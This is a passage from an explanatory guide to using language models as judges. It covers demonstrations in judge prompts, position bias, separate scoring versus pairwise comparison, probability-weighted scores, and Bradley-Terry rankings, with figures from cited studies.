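| Claude-v1 | three | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% | 3.8% |

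All three judges became more consistent, and Claude-v1 improved most. GPT-4 no longer favoured the first answer on average, but its verdict still depended on the order in 18 of the 80 pairs. It favoured whichever answer came first in 8 pairs, down from 24, and whichever came second in 10, up from 4. GPT-3.5 went from a strong bias towards the first answer to a weaker one towards the second.

Learning the output format can't explain much of this change, because GPT-4's replies were all readable without the examples, and Claude-v1 gave slightly more unreadable replies with them. The examples had an even mix of verdicts, which may have weakened the preference for the first answer, but testing that would have required examples with an uneven mix.

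GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-bench stayed about the same when worked examples were added to the prompt. The longer prompts made each call four times as expensive, and Zheng and colleagues worried that the examples might introduce new biases, so they used the zero-shot prompt in their main experiments.

### More consistent, but no more accurate

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders, and a person has a clear preference in every pair. The judge agrees with the person in both orders on 60 pairs and disagrees in both orders on 5. On the other 35, its verdict changes with the order, so it agrees with the person in only one of the two orders. Its agreement over both orders is 60% + 17.5% = 77.5%.

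Demonstrations now make the judge stable on 12 of those 35 pairs, which raises its swap consistency from 65% to 77%. What happens to its agreement depends on which answer it settles on:

| The 12 newly stable pairs | Swap consistency | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| All match the person | 77% | 83.5% |
| 6 match, 6 don't | 77% | 77.5% |
| None match | 77% | 71.5% |

Ties could have the same effect, because Zheng and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as ties. If the demonstrations led GPT-4 to declare a tie in both orders where it had previously picked whichever answer came first, its consistency would rise but the recorded verdict would still be a tie. This may be part of what happened, since one of the three demonstrations was a tie and many of the answers in the position test were nearly equal. The study's results don't separate consistent ties from consistent wins.

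GPT-4 wrote the judgments in the demonstrations, so apart from the researchers' choice of three good ones, the demonstrations gave it little information about how people judge.

### Examples of human judgments

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments instead. Three models labeled text on 29 tasks, such as scoring the fluency of a summary or the risk in a medical question. For each possible label, the prompt included one example whose label the human annotators had agreed on.

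Worked examples barely changed average agreement with people, which rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama 3 70B. Agreement on some tasks changed much more, in both directions. Mixtral's agreement on the coherence of one set of reasoning texts rose from 39% to 86%, but its agreement on whether summaries were factually consistent fell from 69% to 12%.

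Worked examples helped most clearly when Claude scored the fluency of news summaries, where agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Without that task, Claude's average would have fallen by 0.3 points. On the same summaries, its agreement fell for coherence, consistency and relevance, so a developer who had checked only fluency would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The results may be weak because the added examples made the prompts too long for the models to follow well. Van den Burg and colleagues also didn't search for better prompts or examples, so their experiment shows that adding one example per label is unreliable, but it doesn't rule out that other sets of examples would work.

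They got much better results by leaving the prompt alone and translating the judge's labels afterwards. The method fits a table of weights **W** that minimises

‖**ZW** − **Y**‖² + λ‖**W**‖²

where **Z** records the judge's label for each training example, **Y** records the human label, and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. Because each row of **Z** contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the solution is simple. For every label the judge uses, the program substitutes the human label that most often went with it in the training examples.

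In the medical task, the models often answered "non-serious" where a nurse had answered "not medical". Translating one label into the other raised agreement from 6–11% to 68–80%. One or two training examples per label were enough to get most of that gain.

The average relative improvement across all tasks and models was 142%, inflated by a few very low starting points. Llama's agreement on fluency rose from 2.6% to 80.2%, a gain of about 3,000%, and this one task accounts for more than half of Llama's average improvement. All three models ended up within half a percentage point of 80% on fluency, probably because the translation gave nearly every summary the same high score. A translation table that corrects an overly strict judge still can't separate two summaries that the judge gave the same label.

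Examples can have a similarly limited effect on scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Without examples, the judges used a narrow part of the scale, and the spread of their scores was only 32% of the spread of the human scores. Examples raised this to 62%, but the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, so the judges' scores still explained less than 2% of the variation in the human scores.

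Doubling every score's distance from the average doubles the spread without changing the order of the answers or the correlation. A wider spread is still useful when a developer uses a fixed cutoff, such as failing every answer that scores below 5, but it doesn't help much if the judge puts the wrong answers below the cutoff.

### The balance of verdicts

Ahmad and colleagues tested the effect of balance directly. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected a video model's answers by comparing them with reference answers. For each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, they used the same 200 answers throughout and changed only the judge's four demonstrations. Two people also labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

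| Demonstrations that accept the answer | Accepted on NExT-QA | Accepted on MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, different examples | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | **86.0%** | **83.0%** |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three accepting examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 7. With three rejecting examples, it wrongly accepted 33 and wrongly rejected 30. A chatbot developer could thus gain 20 to 30 points on a benchmark by changing the judge's examples, without improving the chatbot. This could easily happen by accident, because people tend to choose good answers as examples.

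To explain why accepting examples matter so much more than rejecting ones, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so accepting examples add to the lean while rejecting ones only cancel it. Their figures give this little support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. They also didn't record the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no", which would have tested the explanation more directly.

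The result depends on a single set of mostly accepting examples, which also had a different mix of question types from the other sets. The experiment tested only one small judge, which gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the same asymmetry may not appear in pairwise comparison. A sensible precaution in pairwise prompts is to put the winning answer first in half of the examples.

Even the choice of a single example can have a large effect. With one example in the prompt, the judge accepted between 53.1% and 71.2% of NExT-QA answers, depending on which of five examples was used, compared with 55.1% with no example. Testing only the most favourable example would have shown a gain of 16 points, but the average gain across all five was 6 points and could easily be due to chance. In these runs the video model was also given the example, so some of the variation comes from changes in its answers. Ahmad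 and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four sets of examples.

### Would more examples help?

Longer prompts let researchers go from three examples to hundreds. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score another model's solutions to 200 school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of GPT-4o's scores changed when they ran the same prompt again. They then added up to 128 randomly chosen examples, each with a score and an explanation from an earlier run without examples. Further tests used up to 512.

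GPT-4o's scores became more repeatable as the number of examples grew, but 256 and 512 examples brought no further improvement. Adding questions and answers without their evaluations made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the scores and explanations. Since a model had written these, GPT-4o may simply have learned to repeat the usual pattern of scores.

Song and colleagues also report better quality, but their evidence is weak. They asked GPT-4o to compare its own evaluations with and without the examples, and it preferred the ones written with many examples, even after they corrected for order and labels. Since maths problems have an answer key, checking whether correct solutions received higher scores than incorrect ones would have been a better test. Song and colleagues argue that evaluations don't need to be completely accurate as long as they are highly consistent. Relying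 on consistency is risky, though, because Tiwari's judges almost always repeated their scores, yet those scores correlated weakly with people's.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used pairs with known preferences from the RewardBench benchmark and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged over four categories of questions.

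| Set-up | Accuracy | Judge's computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| 3 demonstrations | 82.2% | 3.7× |
| 5 demonstrations | 83.3% | 5.8× |
| 7 demonstrations | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Thinking mode | 89.7% | 1.8× |

The first three demonstrations produced about two-thirds of the gain that all seven produced. A written rubric did slightly better than seven demonstrations at less than a sixth of the cost, and turning on the model's thinking mode did much better than either. Demonstrations helped most on difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.4%, and on safety questions, where it rose from 84.2% to 91.7%. Accuracy fell slightly on ordinary chat questions, which the model already judged well.

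Stronger judges don't reliably benefit from examples either. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. A judge passes on a dataset if replacing one of the three human labels per item with the judge's label raises disagreement by no more than about 10%. Judges passed in 75 of 201 judge-dataset pairs without examples and in 71 with them. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from passing on 13 of its 20 datasets to 16, but GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 7 of its 17 to 5. The effect of varying the number of examples depended on the dataset.

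### Choosing the examples

Examples may work better when they come from the same question as the answer being judged. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of seven ways to choose examples for a Llama model that judged whether documents were relevant to a search query. Using many examples from the same query was the most reliable approach. But people must first judge documents for every new query, which removes much of the saving from using an LLM judge.

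*PrivacyAlign* (2026) tests whether AI agents share personal information appropriately, and gives its judges human annotations of other responses to the same prompt. The annotations raised agreement between every pair of judges and brought the judges closer to the researchers' own labels for 60 responses. Whether it is acceptable to pass on a colleague's phone number, for example, depends on the situation, and an annotated response to that exact situation can show which details matter.

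Developers can also choose examples from the judge's mistakes. In their 2024 survey, Li and colleagues describe ALLURE, a method that repeatedly adds cases in which the judge's evaluation was far off. These examples target known weaknesses, but they can also unbalance the verdicts shown in the prompt. For example, if a judge is too generous, most of its corrected mistakes will be rejections.

### When the prompt contradicts the training

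Worked examples are most attractive when a developer wants the judge to apply an unusual standard, such as a safety policy for a particular country. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how far 13 judges follow such information, but it used explanations and written policies, so it is only indirect evidence about worked examples.

On 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the terms.

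The judges' standard was much harder to change. Removing the safety policy from the prompt changed their accuracy by only about 0.02, so they apparently relied on what they had learned in training. Alloula and colleagues then tried two altered policies. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and a stricter one treated even neutral information on sensitive topics as unsafe. Following the new policies would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on the multilingual prompts, but the judges changed only about 5%.

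Most judges classified everything correctly under an absurd policy in which only ball sports were unsafe, so this wasn't a general failure to follow instructions. The other judges erred mainly on prompts that would normally be dangerous but that the sports policy allowed. Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model, got 15% to 45% of those wrong.

The judges responded to the altered policies more than twice as often when the prompt asked for class 1 or class 2 and never mentioned safety, although the categories were otherwise the same. A developer who wants a judge to apply an unusual standard could therefore try neutral labels in the demonstrations too, though a judge that adapts more easily to a developer's policy is also easier to mislead with a bad one.

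## Scoring answers separately or comparing them

A developer has to decide how many answers the judge sees at once. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer calls than comparing pairs, but the scores often tie. Comparing pairs distinguishes close answers better but introduces position bias. Ranking a whole list takes only one call per question but requires a long prompt.

### What each format costs

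Suppose a team evaluates 10 chatbots on 80 questions, the number in MT-bench. The chatbots write 800 answers, and each question gives 45 pairs of answers to compare.

| Format | Calls to the judge | Answers the judge reads | Calls to add an 11th chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | 800 | 800 | 80 |
| Every pair, one order | 3,600 | 7,200 | 800 |
| Every pair, both orders | 7,200 | 14,400 | 1,600 |
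| Each chatbot against one baseline, both orders | 1,440 | 2,880 | 160 |
| List ranking, one order | 80 | 800 | 80 |

Comparisons cost more than the number of calls suggests, because each prompt contains two answers. With ten chatbots, a judge that compares every pair in both orders processes each answer 18 times. With only two chatbots, the formats cost about the same, since scoring both answers and comparing them in both orders each take two calls per question.

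A team can save calls by comparing every chatbot with one baseline, but then the judge never compares the other nine with each other. List ranking seems to need the fewest calls, but adding a chatbot means ranking every list again. Scoring answers separately also avoids preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Five answers, scored or ranked

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. This suggests that an LLM judge will agree with people more consistently when it ranks answers than when it scores them, and some accounts of LLM judges treat this as a general rule.

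An early test contradicts the rule. *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content* (Ji, Gong and colleagues, 2023) collected answers from five models to 3,000 prompts in Chinese. ChatGPT first scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, then ranked all five together in one prompt. Neither judging prompt allowed an explanation. The human ranking for each set of answers averaged the ranks given by three employees of the researchers' company.

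The table compares ChatGPT's rankings with the human ones using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which ChatGPT's first choice was also the human favourite, which would be 20% for random picks.

| Task | Correlation, separate scores | Correlation, list | Same favourite, separate scores | Same favourite, list |
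|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.801 | 0.624 | 74.5% | 26.1% |
| Brainstorming | 0.627 | 0.614 | 82.2% | 38.0% |
| Open questions | 0.434 | 0.378 | 55.5% | 26.9% |
| Code | 0.485 | 0.532 | 70.4% | 36.4% |
| Maths | 0.349 | 0.513 | 59.4% | 43.4% |
| Standard language tasks | 0.303 | 0.353 | 60.5% | 45.3% |
| All | 0.532 | 0.501 | 68.4% | 34.8% |

Scoring answers separately correlated slightly better with human judgments overall and was much better at identifying the answer people preferred. Comparing answers in a list correlated better on code, maths and standard language tasks.

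Ji and colleagues mainly blame the length limit on ChatGPT's prompts, which cut off some answers when all five had to fit. This makes sense for writing, where answers are long and the list did much worse. It is a less convincing reason for the missed favourites, because the list also missed more of them on standard language tasks, where an answer can be just yes or no.

A judge can also miss the favourite while getting most of the order right. If it swaps the top two of five answers and ranks the rest correctly, the correlation is still

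1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9

Something similar may have happened often. People rated ChatGPT's answers well above those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, while ChatGPT as judge rated the two about the same.

Ties may also have inflated the 68.4%. When five answers are scored on a five-point scale, two or more will often share the top score, and Ji and colleagues don't say how they counted ties. If a match with any of the tied answers was enough, separate scoring had an easier test than the list, which always had a single first place.

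The experiment therefore refutes the general rule, but it is weak evidence on whether separate scoring is better with a judge that can read five full answers. Lists worked well for GPT-4o in a 2025 study of judges' probabilities by Wang, Zhang and Choi, who had it rank six answers to each MT-bench question. Its list put pairs of answers in the same order as people 86.8% of the time, compared with at most 83.6% for separate scores and at most 87.3% for pairwise comparisons. One list replaces 30 comparisons, counting both orders. Agreement fell to 83.7% when GPT-4o had to write down its preference for every pair before giving the list. However, asking for the list directly produced the strongest position bias of the list methods they tried.

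When a judge ranks a list, its verdict on two answers can also depend on which other answers are present. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one and asked again. When the replaced answer was last in the prompt, the other two switched order in 7.1% of cases for the 70B model and 10.5% for the 8B model. When it was first, they switched in 13.5% and 17.0% of cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Tripathi and colleagues give no figures for rerunning the same list. Separate scoring avoids the problem because the judge never sees the other answers.

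### Scoring Y higher but preferring X

The same judge can give answer X a lower score than answer Y and still prefer X when it sees both. Suppose Y tells the user to keep basil in a glass of water, and X adds that the fridge blackens the leaves. Scored separately, Y might get an 8 for being correct and brief, while X gets a 7 for being a little long. Comparing them shows that Y is missing a useful warning. Such omissions are hard to notice without seeing an answer that includes the missing information, so the two methods can produce different rankings even when the judge has made no obvious mistake in either.

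In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They count a mismatch if the scores and the comparison favour different answers, or if one is a tie and the other isn't. GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5 didn't match its comparisons for 28% of 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-bench and Arena-Hard.

The main cause, in their view, is that a whole-number score throws away most of what the judge has computed. As G-Eval does, they look at the probability the judge gives to every possible score. Here are three invented answers:

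| | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 3 | 3.95 |
| Answer Y | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 3.55 |
| Answer Z | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |

If the judge reports its most likely score, Y and Z tie and X scores a full point lower. Averaging the scores using the same probabilities puts Z first, X second and Y last, with X 0.4 points ahead of Y. Rounding the averages to whole numbers would give all three answers a 4.

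In one real example from the TrustJudge paper, the judge assigned a travel post about Hawaii a 0.62 probability of scoring 3 and a 0.38 probability of scoring 4. The ordinary score is 3, and the weighted average is 3.38.

TrustJudge takes the same kind of weighted average as G-Eval but has the judge score answers on a 100-point scale instead of a five-point one. It then multiplies the average by 4/99, which shrinks the range of scores to the width of a five-point scale without changing the order of the answers.

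The table shows the share of mismatches for ordinary scores from 1 to 5, for G-Eval-style averages (computed here without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1), and for TrustJudge.

| Judge | Ordinary scores | G-Eval-style average | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

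Most of the improvement came from averaging, which G-Eval had already done in 2023. TrustJudge's additions removed at most another 1.6 percentage points.

Part of the improvement also comes simply from breaking ties. Suppose the scores tie on 20 pairs for which the comparison produces a winner, so all 20 count as mismatches. Breaking those ties with a coin toss would remove about 10 of the mismatches without making the scores any better. Averaging has the same effect because averages rarely tie exactly.

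A better test is whether the new scores are more accurate. Wang, Song and colleagues had people check a set of reference scores, then counted how often TrustJudge came closer to them than ordinary scoring did. Across four judges and two scales, TrustJudge was closer 45% to 57% of the time, with an average of about 53%. TrustJudge thus makes a judge's scores more consistent with its comparisons but only slightly more accurate.

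Training a model to reason doesn't remove the mismatches either. With ordinary scores, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of a reasoning model, had mismatches on 58.8% of pairs, almost twice as many as Llama-3.1-8B itself. TrustJudge lowered this to 49.3%. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training focused on maths made the model lose some of its ability to judge. The model is small, so the result may not apply to large reasoning models.

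### Using all the probabilities

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested accuracy directly, on pairs from RewardBench in which the better answer is known. They found that averages beat most likely scores mainly because they break ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs. On those pairs, the averages picked the better answer 72% of the time. Since a tie earned half a point, breaking the ties was worth

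17% × (72% − 50%) = 3.7 percentage points

Averaging raised GPT-4o from 84.0% to 88.0%, so ties account for nearly all of the 4.0-point gain. By the same calculation, ties account for 6.7 of the 7.1 points that Llama-3.1-8B gained.

A finer scale hardly reduces ties when a judge reports only its most likely score. When GPT-4o's scale grew from 9 points to 99, its ties rose from 17% to 20%, presumably because it kept giving the same few scores. With averages rounded to whole numbers, the finer scale did reduce ties, from 16% to 3%. Developers who want whole-number scores can therefore round after averaging.

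An average also doesn't show how spread out the judge's scores were. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried several ways of comparing the full distributions. One takes the chance that a score drawn for X is higher than one drawn for Y and subtracts the chance that it is lower. For the invented answers above, this gives 0.47 − 0.24 = 0.23 in favour of X, the same winner as with averages. Another method lowers an answer's average if the judge puts much probability on scores below it. This cautious average was slightly more accurate than the plain one, at 88.4% against 88.0% for GPT-4o and 79.9% against 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but such small gains hardly justify a more complicated formula.

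All these methods have less variation in scores to use when the judge writes an explanation first. Doing so cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for one answer from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale.

The best format depended on the judge. The table gives each judge's best accuracy on RewardBench with averaged probabilities, with or without an explanation.

| Judge | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
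|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 63.9% |

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o did better when it compared answers, while the three small models did better when they scored them separately. They think a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer. They recommend pairwise comparison for large judges, with list ranking as a cheaper alternative, and separate scoring for small ones. Their advice for large judges is based on GPT-4o alone.

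### Do tied answers really differ?

If a judge gives two answers the same score, they may be equally good, or one may be better in a way the scale doesn't show. The distinction matters most when a program has to pick the best of several answers to one question.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, all written by Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. A program picked the answer with the highest score, choosing at random among ties. Reference scores that came with the data served as the measure of quality. Landesberg reports how much of the possible gain the judge achieved:

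recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average. A judge that gives all four the same score does no better than random, so its recovery is 0%, while a judge that always picks the 0.90 answer has a recovery of 100%.

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 66.5% of the time. A routine check would have missed the problem, because GPT-5's scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general, which doesn't help with choosing among answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27.

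Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of the pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score when scoring them separately, although the reference scores favoured one. When comparing them directly, it picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time. That rate rose from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose scores were far apart. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally.

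The advantage disappeared when the judge had to choose the best of four answers by comparing all six pairs. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores, and separate scoring used about half as many tokens. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. The GPT-5 result is hard to reconcile with the larger experiment, where its recovery with separate scores was only 21.0%. The 40 prompts may have been unusual, and they are too few to show which format is better for choosing among four answers.

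The choice of judge can matter as much as whether it scores answers separately or compares them. When judges scored answers separately on a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's scores recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, Claude Sonnet 4's recovered 47.7%, and Llama-3.3-70B's recovered 18.6%.

A developer who prefers separate scores can also ask for each score several times and average the results. On 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. The judge's accuracy in picking the best answer changed much less, rising from 48.4% to 51.4%. Another version scored every answer once and rescored only the top two when they were close. It reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

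### Winners without a clear difference

A judge that almost never declares a tie will also name winners when two answers are equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times and score the answers separately 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges still usually named a winner, but not always the same one. For 28% of the pairs, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict, and in the worst case 56% did.

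The study also randomized the order of the answers, so position bias probably explains part of this instability. Turning off random variation in the judges' output lowered the average share of these minority verdicts from about 14% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Separate scores also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for the same answer, so a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The margin for the difference between two single scores is 1.7 points, so an 8 and a 9 from one run each are weak evidence that the second answer is better. To detect a difference of 0.36 points reliably, a developer would need about 22 scores for each answer, and for 0.19 points about 77.

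The study concludes that comparisons can suggest a difference where there is none. That may be true, but its scores can't prove it, because both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. Landesberg's experiment shows that such scores can hide real differences. But the 78.5% covers only pairs in which one answer had a higher reference score, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 named a winner without a good reason. Comparisons probably reveal some differences that scores miss and suggest others that don't exist.

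Repeating the comparison helps distinguish the two cases, because an invented preference should be less stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 11 comparisons on average to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. For the team with 10 chatbots and 80 questions, this would increase the number of calls from 3,600 to 39,600. Repeating only the comparisons between answers with similar scores would take fewer calls.

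### Comparisons magnify style

Comparing answers can also draw the judge's attention to the wrong differences. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) give the example of an interviewer choosing between two engineers, one who speaks more fluently and one who has better technical skills. Side by side, the difference in fluency is obvious and may decide the choice, even though the job is technical. An interviewer who assessed each candidate alone against the requirements would be less likely to make this mistake.

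They tested the idea on MT-bench and on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which has 319 pairs of answers in which the worse answer looks better. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | LLMBar, separate scores | LLMBar, comparison | MT-bench, separate scores | MT-bench, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
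| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every judge did better on the misleading pairs when it scored the answers separately, and better on the ordinary pairs when it compared them. On the misleading pairs, comparing hurt GPT-4o the least, by 1.9 points, which suggests that misleading answers affect stronger judges less.

The advantage of comparisons on MT-bench is exaggerated because Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores there, but probability-weighted averages on LLMBar. Whole-number scores often tie, and a tie counts as wrong whenever people preferred one answer. With weighted averages on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, GPT-4o was 90.2% accurate when it scored answers separately and 93.9% when it compared them, a gap of less than 4 points rather than the 17 on MT-bench.

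In one LLMBar pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, drug development and several other applications. The other describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its route. The user wanted one example, so people preferred the vacuum cleaner answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two and chose the list because it covered more fields. When it assessed the list alone, it pointed out that the answer gave many examples instead of one.

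When a judge picks the worse answer, its explanation often describes that answer's flaws correctly. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict and found that 64 did this.

In a more direct test, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-bench and had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, while keeping its facts and mistakes. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of cases when judges compared the two answers, and in about 9% when they scored each one separately. Results were similar across the four judges, which were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the larger models weren't clearly more resistant to the style changes.

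Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since a more confident or polite answer can be better for the user. Tripathi and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, where they told the judge to consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program had checked that both answers followed every instruction, so the right verdict was always a tie. The judge tied 85% to 93% of the pairs when it scored answers separately, but only 2% to 7% when it compared them.

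Separate scores are robust to changes in tone because the judge gives most decent answers the same score, but for the same reason they don't reflect small improvements in content. Ignoring small differences was always correct in the formatting test, but in Landesberg's experiment it left GPT-5 choosing at random among answers it could partly tell apart.

Jeong and colleagues' method, PREPAIR, is meant to combine the benefits of both formats. The judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other. It then receives both answers with their analyses and picks a winner. On the misleading LLMBar pairs, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 77.7% to 80.9% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. Asking for the same two analyses while both answers were visible raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only to 68.7%, so the improvement came from analyzing the answers separately.

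On MT-bench, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 67.9% to 65.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 67.2% to 64.1%, and made almost no difference for GPT-4o. It is therefore most useful when answers may be written to impress the judge, such as when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts. The extra computation is modest if a program saves and reuses the analyses. For 10 chatbots and 80 questions, the judge would write 800 analyses before its 3,600 comparisons, though each comparison prompt would also be longer.

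## From single verdicts to a ranking of chatbots

A pairwise judge produces a long list of results, such as a win for X over Y on question 12, but a leaderboard needs one number per chatbot.

### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

The method that requires the fewest judgments compares every chatbot with one fixed baseline and reports its win rate, counting a tie as half a win. AlpacaEval does this with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. A round robin compares every chatbot with every other and scores each by its average win rate. Zheng and colleagues reported this average for the six chatbots on MT-bench.

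Average win rates are misleading when chatbots face different opponents, because one that mostly meets weak opponents will win more often. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving each chatbot *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and assuming that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

Two equally strong chatbots each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only the differences matter, so one chatbot's strength can be set to zero. (The position and length terms described earlier are additions to this formula.)

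Suppose a judge compares three chatbots on 100 questions per pair, without ties:

| Pair | Verdicts | Win rate in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60 to 40 | 58.9% |
| Y against Z | 70 to 30 | 68.9% |
| X against Z | 75 to 25 | 76.1% |

To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make these 300 verdicts most probable. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities:

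60 ln P(X beats Y) + 40 ln P(Y beats X) + 70 ln P(Y beats Z) + …

With Z at zero, the best fit is 0.80 for Y and 1.16 for X. The fit isn't exact because the model has only two strengths to adjust and three results to match. The first two results imply odds of 60/40 × 70/30 = 3.5 that X beats Z, or a 78% chance, but X won only 75%, so the fitted strengths are a compromise. If X and Z had never met, the model would predict 78%.

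At the best fit, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 58.9 + 76.1 = 135 wins for X, which is how many it had. In a complete round robin with the same number of questions per pair, a chatbot that the model rates higher has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more wins. The model therefore ranks the chatbots in the same order as their average win rates. The order can differ only when some pairs meet more often than others, as on Chatbot Arena.

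Many leaderboards convert the strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174. X's lead over Z then becomes 201 points.

### When the baseline decides the order

All these methods assume that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Suppose instead that the judge prefers X to Y on 70 of 100 questions, Y to Z on 60, and Z to X on 55. This is a preference cycle, and the ranking depends entirely on the baseline:

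| Baseline | X's win rate | Y's win rate | Z's win rate | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 30% | 55% | Z, X, Y |
| Y | 70% | 50% | 40% | X, Y, Z |
| Z | 45% | 60% | 50% | Y, Z, X |
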